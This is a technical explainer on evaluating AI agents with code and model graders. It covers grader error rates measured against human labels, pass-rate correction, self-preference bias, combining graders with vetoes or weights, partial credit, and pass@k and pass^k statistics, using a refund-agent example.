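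For the banking tasks, Gandalf also received a file of banking conventions and inspection advice, along with tools for looking up market data and company filings. Dücker and colleagues tested Gandalf with both, with each alone, and with neither. F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881, so they found no measurable gain in accuracy from either. The file did make Gandalf stricter, which raised recall and lowered precision by similar amounts.

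They suggest that the extras may have been redundant because the tested agents had already saved the market data and filings they used, and many criteria include the expected value, for example "within ±5% of $102.1bn". If so, the expected values provided much of the help that guidance would otherwise give. All four versions could still open files and run commands, so the test doesn't measure how much Gandalf gains from being an agent.

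The study covers only one trial of each banking task. It doesn't show how well the graders would work on different attempts at the same task, or on attempts by stronger agents, whose mistakes may be harder to find.

The people who ran the comparison also built Gandalf, the winning grader, and based its design on the types of check they had found in an earlier version of the same banking rubrics. The other three graders came from elsewhere and used their own standard prompts. Anyone can rerun the banking comparison because its data and code are public, but the productivity tasks are not public.

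The approach also seems to work for other developers. Harbor's developers independently built a similar grader, RewardKit, which also works as an agent inside the environment. Dücker and colleagues ran RewardKit on the banking tasks with four OpenAI models. Gandalf was measurably better with only one of them, by 0.012, and RewardKit cost 24 to 44% less with all four.

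## Measuring a model grader's errors against human labels

A model grader fails some clear messages and passes some confusing ones. The shop can measure both error rates by having people judge a sample of the same messages, then use those rates to correct the grader's reported pass rate.

### Labelling a sample

If 95% of the agent's messages are good, a random sample of 100 will contain about five bad ones, too few to show how often the grader catches a bad message. The shop can add failures from older versions of the agent, or from a weaker model that attempts the same tasks. Deliberately written bad messages are quicker to collect, but they may also be easier for the grader to catch. Choosing trials by the grader's verdicts, for example 50 passes and 50 fails, distorts the error rates unless the shop reweights the results.

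Two people then label every message without seeing each other's labels or the grader's verdicts. Where they disagree, they go back to the message and settle on one label. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure on a large scale in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* to build RuVerBench, a benchmark for model graders. Hired annotators and an internal group separately labelled 2,458 criteria as met or unmet. They agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers rechecked the rest against the evidence. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per criterion. Written rules settled many doubtful cases in advance. For instance, an agent's plan to do something didn't count as doing it.

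The shop should split its labelled messages into two parts. It can use one to adjust the grader's prompt and hold out the other to measure the grader's errors. It can test later versions on the held-out part too, but if it keeps choosing whichever version does best there, those messages will gradually become tuning data, and the shop will need fresh labels.

Labelling often changes the grading criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that developers kept revising their criteria as they graded a model's outputs, which it calls "criteria drift". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also observed this drift, but asks how much people were improving the criteria and how much they were fitting them to the particular outputs they were grading.

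Suppose the managers decide, after labeling 40 messages, that "within a week" is close enough to "five working days". The first 40 labels then follow a different rule from the rest, so the managers have to redo them. They should settle the criteria before they label the held-out part. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of reporting questions for model graders, includes a question about whether teams changed their criteria after tuning the grader.

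### Four measures of agreement

Suppose people have labelled 400 messages and the grader has judged them too:

| | People say good | People say bad |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 361 | 4 |
| Grader fails | 19 | 16 |

Raw agreement is the share of messages on which the verdicts match, here 377 of 400, or 94.25%. Sensitivity is the share of good messages that the grader passes, 361 of 380, or 95%. Specificity is the share of bad messages that it fails, 16 of 20, or 80%. (Dücker and colleagues' recall on unmet criteria is the same thing as specificity.)

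Raw agreement is misleading when most trials pass, for the same reason that accuracy was misleading on the banking criteria. A grader that passed every message would reach 95% agreement, slightly more than this grader did.

Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People passed 95% of the messages and the grader passed 91.25%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.95 × 0.9125 + 0.05 × 0.0875, or 87.1% of messages. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is about 0.55 for this grader and 0 for a grader that passes everything.

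But kappa still depends on the mix of good and bad messages. If the same grader judged 200 good and 200 bad messages with the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would be 0.75. The shop should therefore report sensitivity and specificity, which also show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. It needs enough bad messages to estimate specificity well. If the grader catches 16 of 20, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 58% to 92%, but if it catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

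### RuVerBench

RuVerBench uses balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing scores 50. So does a grader that always answers "met", even on the coding part of the benchmark, where 83% of the criteria are met. Peng and colleagues calculate the score for each category of criterion and then average the categories. They tested 18 models, giving each one criterion at a time:

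| | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled criteria | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
| Best model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Second-best model | 92.2 (Kimi K2.6) | 86.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models came close to the human scores. Each human score is the average of the two labelling groups' scores against the final labels. On coding, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal group 86.2. The comparison also favours people, because the researchers rechecked only the criteria on which the groups disagreed. When both groups made the same mistake, it became the final label, and a model that got the criterion right lost points.

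Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so a grader will probably do worse on a rubric that nobody has cleaned up. The benchmark dates from June 2026, so newer models may do better.

In research reports, the graders were least accurate on logic and facts. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format but 86.4 on logic. In coding transcripts, they were least accurate on tool use and on project or system rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning but only 72.1 on tools. But the tools category has only about 92 criteria. If unmet criteria are as common there as in the rest of the coding part, about 16 of them are unmet, and each one a grader misses lowers its score by about three points.

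Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of error. Graders accepted partial evidence. For example, one passed a report whose table left out required fields. Graders also added requirements, as when Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a filter for copied code because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

The three leading models made largely different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on research and 21% on coding. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding transcripts and lenient on research reports. The shop therefore can't assume that a grader's error rates on a published benchmark apply to refund messages.

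### Prompt wording, batching and voting

Peng and colleagues also tried different ways of running six of the models on a fifth of the data. A prompt that demanded explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi was the strongest of the six on coding, so the pattern doesn't hold consistently. It is therefore safer to test each prompt with the model that will use it.

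Batching lowered scores much more on long transcripts. With four or five criteria per call, every model's coding score fell, and five models lost 15 to 35 points. On research reports, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Gandalf could judge many criteria in one session without losing accuracy, but it could look up evidence for each one. These graders had to find all the evidence in one long text.

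The researchers also ran the same grader several times and took the majority verdict. The gain reached 4.3 points on coding and about 1 point on research reports, with most of it coming within three to five votes. More votes don't keep helping because voting improves accuracy only on criteria where a single call is usually right. If a single call is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time, but if it is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right just 22% of the time. With nine votes, GPT-OSS-120B's coding score was 3.6 points lower than with one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, likewise found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but no more accurate.

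### A check on 50 tasks

Most benchmarks check their graders on far fewer labels. In *AGENCYBENCH*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had four experts score 50 held-out tasks from a set of long agent assignments. They report a kappa of 0.93 between the human and model scores, without a confidence interval.

For a rough idea of the uncertainty, suppose the scores had been passes and fails, with half the tasks passing. A kappa of 0.93 would then mean about two disagreements in 50, and the interval for kappa would be roughly 0.73 to 0.98. The real scores run from 0 to 10, so the true interval may differ.

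This check supports the claim that the graders broadly agreed with experts on these tasks. It can't show whether the graders were too strict or too lenient, because a single kappa doesn't separate the two. It also gives little evidence about any one of the benchmark's six kinds of task, because each would have about eight labelled examples if the sample was evenly spread.

### Correcting the pass rate

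A grader's passes consist of the good trials it accepts and the bad trials it wrongly accepts:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true pass rate gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the grader would report:

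| True pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 95% | 91.25% |
| 91% | 88.25% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 50% |

The grader makes a weak agent look better than it is and a strong agent look worse. It also shrinks every difference in pass rate by a quarter, because the denominator is 0.75. If the true pass rate falls from 95% to 91%, the shop sees a drop of only three points. A perfect agent would score 95%, so a team that expects a regression eval to reach 100% could spend days looking for failures that don't exist.

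### How precise the correction is

The corrected rate is uncertain because the shop has graded a limited number of trials and labelled a limited number of messages. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine both sources in one variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/b + t² × sens(1 − sens)/g] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate over n trials, t is the corrected rate, and b and g are the numbers of bad and good messages that people have labelled. If the shop has graded 400 new trials and labelled 100 messages of each kind, the interval at a true pass rate of 95% is about ±6.6 points, before Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples.

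Most of that uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, because nearly all the trials are good. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels gives about 170 good messages and 30 bad ones, which would narrow the interval to ±5.6. That split is best for estimating a high pass rate, but a shop that mainly wants to know how often the grader misses bad messages should label more bad ones.

If the shop only wants to know one version's pass rate, it would do better without the grader. Human labels on 200 random trials would give an interval of about ±3 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. None of the seven graders they examined did better than using the human labels directly.

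The grader is worthwhile when the shop can reuse its error rates for many versions of the agent. Errors in those rates also matter less when the shop compares two versions. With the 200 evenly split labels, an observed drop of 3 points corrects to a drop of between 3.6 and 4.5 points, ignoring random variation between trials.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews, which GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not similar. It estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 from 164 labelled pairs. It computed intervals by repeatedly resampling the papers and redrawing the sensitivity and specificity, so the intervals reflect uncertainty in both the sample of papers and these two estimates.

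Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the error rates. People label a random sample of the current trials, and the shop adjusts the grader's overall pass rate by the difference between the human and grader pass rates in the sample. If people pass 95% of the sample and the grader passes 91%, the shop adds four points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this gives narrower intervals than the 1978 formula when samples are large. But Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the labelled sample has a different pass rate from the new trials. The formula is therefore the better choice for a shop that has added failures to its sample.

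### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for the labelled messages and the new ones. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent write longer messages that are just as good, but the grader passes 91% of the good ones, down from 95%. The true pass rate is still 95%, but the observed rate falls from 91.25% to 87.45%. Correcting with the old error rates gives 89.9%, which increases the false drop from 3.8 points to 5.1.

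*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case on biology questions, in which correcting for the grader's errors made a comparison of two models less accurate. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader was far worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity plus specificity minus one of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

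Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. A version of prediction-powered inference that used labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. No correction can help much here, because the grader was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers.

Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. This can still miss a difference that distorts the comparison. On maths questions, the difference in error rates was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the two models were practically equal.

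The correction also doesn't work when the grader reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines graders of customer-transaction agents, points out that the true failure rate could then be almost anything, and that only human labels can narrow it down.

### Preference for a grader's own family

A grader's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with yes-or-no criteria that code could verify. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when GPT-5 had written the program as when an unrelated model had. GPT-5's verdicts were correct 97% of the time overall, so this ratio concerns a small number of errors.

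On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The effect varied between models, and Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more strictly than other models' answers. A majority vote among graders from several model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

Newer models also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer doctors' questions and then rank all eight answers. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 places on average. The graders didn't know which model wrote each answer, and telling them reduced the effect only slightly.

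In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for other models in the same family. Graders from four families of older open models gave models in their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other graders gave those models. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because graders tended to favour text that was easier for them to predict.

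*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of self-preference, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference after adjusting for answer quality. These results may differ from those of Ansari's and Awuni's teams partly because those teams asked graders to rank or choose answers. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much stronger in direct comparisons than in rubric grading.

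This matters most when the shop is choosing a new model for its agent and one candidate comes from the grader's family. The shop can use a grader from a family that none of the candidates belong to, or label messages from each candidate by hand and compare the grader's error rates across candidates.

### Replacing the grader

Suppose the shop's March report shows a pass rate of 91% and its April report shows 87%, but the shop switched to a newer grader in between. It can find the cause by running both graders on the stored trials from both months:

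| Trials | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| March | 91% | 87% |
| April | 91% | 87% |

Here the agent hasn't changed, and the new grader is stricter. If the old grader had also given April 87%, the agent would be the more likely cause. The shop has to make this comparison while the old grader is still available. During the work for *LLM Judges as Raters*, a provider cut off access to one of the models. An upgrade within the same model family also moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.

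A newer model grader isn't reliably stricter or more accurate than the one it replaces. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three upgrades on a fixed set of research proposals. The new Qwen grader was more lenient, and the new Gemma grader may have been slightly stricter. The new Mistral grader gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found a robust gain in accuracy in only one of the upgrades it compared, from a very small Qwen model to a slightly larger one.

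Zhang and Yang recommend a trial run of about 200 calls before switching to a new grader. If the new grader doesn't distinguish good work from bad, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the items differently from the old grader, the team should regrade its old results. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, a simple adjustment is enough.

Running both graders shows where they disagree, and human labels show which one is right. Labels also help when a provider changes a model without announcing it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the current grader rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Because the items stay the same, any shift in the gap between the grader and the human labels must come from a change in the grader. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs. The choice of significance test matters, because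 repeating an ordinary one after every new item raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

A fixed set of labels can't show that the shop's customers have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can agree with people less often on new kinds of cases. If the shop starts selling furniture and customers ask for partial refunds on scratched tables, labels from lamp refunds won't show how well the grader handles those messages. The shop should keep the old labels to detect changes in the grader, and have people label a few dozen recent messages whenever its products or policies change.

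## Combining several graders into one verdict

The shop now has three graders for the refund task: a state check on the refund and the ticket, a transcript rule about the identity check, and a rubric with three criteria for the message. Some trials will pass one grader and fail another, so the shop needs a rule that combines the results into a single pass or fail.

### Three rules for the refund task

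Anthropic lists three options: every grader must pass, the combined weighted score must reach a threshold, or a hybrid of the two. One useful hybrid requires certain graders to pass and the weighted score of the rest to reach a threshold.

Suppose a trial scores 1 on each code check it passes and 0 on each one it fails. The message scores the share of its three criteria that it meets. With invented weights, the shop could pass a trial under any of these conditions:

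- All must pass: the refund, identity and message scores are all 1.
- Weighted sum: 0.5 × refund + 0.2 × identity + 0.3 × message is at least 0.75.
- Veto: identity × (0.7 × refund + 0.3 × message) is at least 0.75.

To make the rules comparable, the model grader here scores the message in every trial, even when the agent issued no refund:

| Trial | Refund | Identity | Message | All must pass | Weighted sum | Veto |
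|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 | Pass | 1.0, pass | 1.0, pass |
| Correct refund, identity never checked | 1 | 0 | 3 of 3 | Fail | 0.8, pass | 0, fail |
| Correct conduct, unclear message | 1 | 1 | 1 of 3 | Fail | 0.8, pass | 0.8, pass |
| Polite message, no refund | 0 | 1 | 3 of 3 | Fail | 0.5, fail | 0.3, fail |

The weighted sum gives 0.8 to both the agent that never checked the customer's identity and the agent that wrote an unclear message, even though the first mistake can send money to a stranger and the second leaves a customer unsure when the money will arrive.

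Requiring every grader to pass catches the missing identity check but also rejects the unclear message. Rejecting the message is right if unclear messages make customers write in again. If the shop can accept unclear messages for now, the veto rule gives the most sensible verdicts.

With so few graders, the shop could also write the veto rule as a sentence: the agent must verify the customer, make the correct refund and meet at least one message criterion. This is equivalent to the formula, because a correct refund scores 0.7 and one criterion adds 0.1. A manager would probably be more likely to question why one criterion is enough after reading the sentence than after reading the weights.

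### Why good work can't make up for a violation

*Claw-Eval*, the suite from Ye and colleagues, uses a veto of this kind:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion is the weighted score on the task's rubric. Robustness measures recovery from errors that the harness injects. It is the share of tool types with at least one failure that the agent later got to work. Safety is 0 if the agent breaks any forbidden-action rule. A trial passes with a score of at least 0.75.

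Multiplying by a safety score of zero makes the total zero, however well the agent did otherwise. If safety were instead one term in a sum, with a weight of 0.2, an agent that broke a rule and did everything else perfectly would score 0.8 and pass. In any weighted sum, a trial can fail one grader and still pass unless that grader's weight is greater than 1 minus the threshold. The shop could therefore make the trial without the identity check fail by raising that check's weight to 0.3, but the trial would still count as 0.7 in the agent's average score.

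*VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark of personal assistants, uses a weighted score and gives safety checks the largest weights to keep agents from masking unsafe actions with routine work. The weights only partly prevent this, because an agent that acts unsafely loses many points but keeps those it earned elsewhere.

Ye and colleagues treat minor and severe violations alike because, they argue, an agent that takes one forbidden, irreversible action is not "partially deployable". They also record the type of each violation, so anyone who disagrees can apply milder penalties without rerunning the agents.

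A veto can be too blunt, though. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, where failing a mandatory requirement reduces the score to zero. Approval errors reduced the score to zero in 41 attempts. In 31 of them the agent paid without prior approval, in five it paid more than the approved amount, and in five it paid $20.47 too little. Few managers would consider these errors equally serious, even if a bank may have good reasons to insist on the exact amount.

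The shop should reserve the veto for actions that are worse than not helping the customer, and give it only to graders that rarely fail good trials. These graders are usually written in code.

Ye and colleagues' formula counts robustness as 1 when there is nothing to recover from, and their main tests injected no errors. Every trial without a violation therefore started with 0.2 from robustness and needed a completion score of only about 0.69 to pass.

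The weights hardly changed how the models ranked. When the weight on completion varied from 0.5 to 1, the ranking by average score had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.93 with the original (1 means an identical order). But a company deciding whether its agent is good enough needs the score itself, which does depend on the weights.

### All-or-nothing rubrics

The same choice arises within a rubric. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or answering an email, over 84,600 attempts. A language model grades 90 of the tasks, using rubrics with a median of 7.5 criteria. An attempt that misses any criterion fails the task.

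In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for four people, two of them with allergies, and name the exact files behind its decision on budget and timing. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but met all nine criteria in only 220. In 518 others, it failed only because it didn't name the required sources.

A criterion about the files is fair because the user asked for them. But the criterion requires five particular sources, while the user asked only for the ones the agent used. An attempt that names four of the five gets the same verdict as one that sends the group to a closed restaurant.

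When no criterion fails but the grader finds one ambiguous, Koc and colleagues call the attempt "unresolved" and count it as not passing. This happened only 11 times, so it made no difference to their results.

*Autorubric* lets the user decide how to score a criterion that the grader can't assess, but other benchmarks fix this in advance. *DuMateBench* (2026) counts such a criterion as zero. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) leaves it out and reports separately how much of the checklist the grader could decide.

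Counting unresolved trials as not passing is the cautious choice when deciding whether to release an agent. The shop should still record them separately from failures, because a sudden increase in unresolved trials may mean that the harness has stopped saving part of the transcript.

### Partial credit

All-or-nothing verdicts don't show partial progress. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. Its example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but never processes the refund. That agent is closer to working than one that fails immediately.

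The argument for partial credit is stronger for long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of desktop work, replaced its predecessor's pass-or-fail scoring with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Qin and colleagues describe three failed runs of one spreadsheet task that met three, five and nine of its nine requirements. A developer would want to know which of these runs the agent produced.

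But the run that met all nine had saved a file that the benchmark's official tests rejected, so the user might have received nothing usable. When runs that passed the official tests were paired with runs that failed them, across a larger set, the passing run had the higher partial score in only about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Partial credit can also reward an agent for doing nothing. On *MacAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 fully passed 48.6% of the tasks that involve several applications and scored 64.1% with partial credit. Some of the checks confirm that the agent left existing files alone, so even a combination of model and agent harness that completed no tasks earned a few points. In the refund task, a check that no other customer's record changed would reward an agent that crashed on startup. Such a check works better if passing it earns no points and failing it fails the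 whole task.

Polished work on the wrong problem can earn even more credit. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) has 223 professional tasks in which the model must first recognize what is really going on, for example that a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline suggests the buyer thinks the company is underpriced. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Such answers still met about half of the other criteria, so they would have earned substantial credit without this rule.

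Choosing between average scores and full passes can even change which model looks better. On Rupawalla's single-turn tasks, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 to 0.438) but fewer full passes (77 to 84 out of 200). Gemini earned partial credit on 28 attempts and Claude on four. Both gaps are small enough to be luck, but the two measures ranked the models differently on the same attempts.

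In the refund table, the trial with no refund scores 0.5 under the weighted sum. For a developer, this is useful evidence that the identity check and the message already work. But the customer has a message promising $80 that will never arrive, which is arguably worse than an immediate error. The shop should use partial scores to guide development and full passes to decide what to release to customers. *MyPCBench* (2026) and *ClawForge* (2026) report both, calculated from the same checks, so the second number takes almost no extra work.

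### How grader errors add up

Every grader that can fail a trial can also fail it by mistake. Suppose the state check wrongly fails 1% of good trials, the transcript rule 2% and the model grader 8%. If the errors are independent and all three graders must pass, an agent that never makes a mistake will score:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.893, or about 89%

Long rubrics have the same problem. With ten criteria and a false-fail rate of 2% on each, a faultless agent passes all ten about 82% of the time (0.98^10). *Continual Learning Exam* requires an agent to meet about 27 criteria per level. If its grader wrongly failed 1% of them, a faultless agent would pass 76% of levels on its first submission. Because agents must pass each level to reach the next, a faultless agent would complete all five levels in 26% of tasks.

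Real error rates are harder to estimate. Koc and colleagues' grader failed 16 of the 202 criteria that human labelers passed, or about 8%. If every criterion independently had that error rate, a faultless agent would pass a task with 7.5 criteria only 54% of the time. But GPT-6.2 Astra passed 70% of attempts in its best setup, so the 8% rate can't apply independently to every criterion.

This is partly because they used the grader's verdicts to help choose the sample. If the grader passes 90% of criteria across the whole benchmark, the same labels imply a false-fail rate of about 2.3%, and a faultless agent would pass about 84% of the time.

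*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats false passes as the dangerous error and false fails as merely wasteful. This is reasonable for a single trial, but a faultless agent that scores 89% over 400 trials would have about 43 false fails, and two or three real failures would be easy to overlook among that many.

The shop could tolerate one failed criterion in ten. A faultless agent would then score about 98% instead of 82%, but an agent that really missed the same criterion every time would still pass about 83% of its trials. This tolerance makes sense only if no single criterion is essential to the shop.

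### When errors occur together

Graders' errors are often related. For example, a transcript that the harness cut off too early can fail several criteria at once. With ten criteria and a 2% error rate on each, a faultless agent scores 98% if all the errors fall on the same trials and 80% if no two errors ever coincide. Independent errors give 82%, which is close to the worst case.

Rupawalla had two models grade the same attempts at banking tasks. The models agreed on 97.0% of the model-graded criteria in single-turn tasks and 96.4% in multi-turn tasks. They agreed slightly more often on whether the whole task passed (97.8% for single-turn and 98.6% for multi-turn), even though every task combines several requirements.

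Some disagreements probably fell on the same attempts. Others didn't change the verdict because the attempt had already failed for another reason. A grader's mistake is more likely to change the verdict when the agent is nearly faultless, because few of its attempts fail for another reason.

Correlated errors do more harm when two graders check for the same fault. If each grader misses 20% of bad trials, both will miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same trials. Anthropic compares layers of evaluation to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. A second grader helps only if it catches trials that the first one misses, so a second model grader with the same prompt may add very little.

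Errors can also repeat across trials of one task. If the model grader is given a refund time of three working days when the policy is five, it will fail every correct message, so running more trials won't help.

### Which grader to run first

The harness should first run the code checks, which take little compute, and then run the model grader only if the message score could change the verdict. Under the veto rule, a trial without an identity check has already failed. Under the weighted sum, the same trial gets 0.5 for the refund and could still pass with a good message, so the model grader has to run.

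The savings from skipping trials that fail the code checks depend on the task. Suppose 400 of 1,000 trials fail. At the prices Dücker and colleagues paid for transcript-only grading, skipping them would save about $1,350 on investment-banking tasks but only about $24 on short tasks like the refund, so the shop might as well grade every trial.

Skipping also means the shop wouldn't know whether the messages in the failed trials were any good, since the clarity score would cover only the trials that passed the code checks. If a new prompt helped the agent complete refunds for difficult customers, more of those conversations would reach the model grader, and the clarity score might fall even though no message had become worse. A team that needs to save money can have the model grader score a random tenth of the skipped trials, or go back to the saved transcripts when it has a question.

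People should review by hand the trials where graders disagree. With the error rates above, about 31 of a faultless agent's 400 trials would pass both code checks and fail only the model grader. Correcting those verdicts would raise the score from 89% to 97%. The shop should also read trials in which the agent says it issued the refund but the state check finds none, because either the agent or the check is wrong.

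A harness can also reduce the effect of a model grader's mistakes by limiting the grader's share of the score. In *OSWorld 2.0*, model grading accounts for 11.5% of the total score and at most half of the score on any task.

### Keeping each grader's result

The harness should store every grader's result with the combined verdict. Koc and colleagues found that 4,560 of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, about 11%, failed a safety criterion. The combined verdicts alone would not distinguish those attempts from the 33,858 that were safe but incorrect. Rupawalla's stored results also show that in 173 of 574 single-turn attempts with a correct main decision, the agent didn't complete the required actions.

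A combined score can also stay the same while something important gets worse. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of trials that skip the identity check from 1% to 4% and lowers the share with an unclear message from 9% to 6%. If the two problems never occur in the same trial, the pass rate is 90% before and after the change.

A stored result for one refund trial could look like this:

```
task: lamp-refund        trial: 3
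refund_check:            pass
verified_before_refund:  fail    (refund at step 4, no identity check)
message_criteria:        amount met, reason met, waiting time met
combined:                pass    (weighted sum, version 1)
```

The record should also show when a grader didn't run, so that nobody mistakes a skipped check for a failed one. If the shop later decides that a missing identity check should be a veto, it can recalculate its old verdicts from these records without rerunning the agent or the graders.

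## Repeated trials and the size of random variation

Once every trial has a single verdict, the shop can calculate a pass rate. If it reruns the suite the next day without changing anything, the pass rate will probably be slightly different. The shop needs to know how much the rate varies by chance before it attributes a higher rate to a new prompt.

### pass@k and pass^k

The share of trials that pass estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials of the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as fixing a bug. pass^k better fits the shop's refund agent, which should handle the same request correctly every time.

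Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard way to estimate both. If a task has m recorded trials and c of them passed:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from m, so k can't be larger than m. Suppose the refund agent passes 8 of 10 trials. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of them contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Only two trials failed, so any three include at least one pass, and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Cubing the 80% pass rate gives 51% for pass^3, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

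For a whole suite, the harness has to apply the formulas to each task and then average the results. Suppose one task passes 100% of the time and another 50%. Their pass^3 values are 100% and 12.5%, which average 56%. Cubing the average pass rate of 75% gives 42%, which is too low. Using the average pass rate to calculate pass@3 gives 98%, which is too high, since the correct value is 94%.

The error can be much larger on real benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents, one of which solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 0.5% of them in all five of five attempts. Its actual rate (pass^5) was 15.5%, because it solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. For the same reason, its pass@5 was 52.9% rather than 88%.

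### When services fail

Ye and colleagues used both measures in *Claw-Eval* to test how agents cope with unreliable services. They gave each call to a simulated service a fixed chance of going wrong, from 0 to 60%. When a call went wrong, the service rejected it for exceeding a rate limit (35% of cases), reported an internal error (35%), or took two to four seconds longer to answer (30%). Three models attempted the 161 office tasks at four error rates.

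pass@3 stayed nearly flat, while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best. Its pass^3 fell from 70.8% to 56.5%, and the gap between its two scores grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points. The agents could usually still complete a task once in three attempts, but they did so much less consistently.

Arithmetic explains some of this contrast. If failing services lower an agent's chance of success on a task from 95% to 85%, pass@3 falls by only about 0.3 points, but pass^3 falls from 86% to 61%. The scoring formula probably contributes too, because an agent that never recovers from a failure loses its robustness marks and then needs a completion score of about 0.94 to pass, instead of 0.69. Still, a shop that tests only with services that always work will probably overestimate how consistently its agent performs for customers.

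### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score varies when the same setup is run repeatedly. They tested three open models with two agent harnesses and two temperature settings on SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug-fixing tasks described earlier. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 trials in total.

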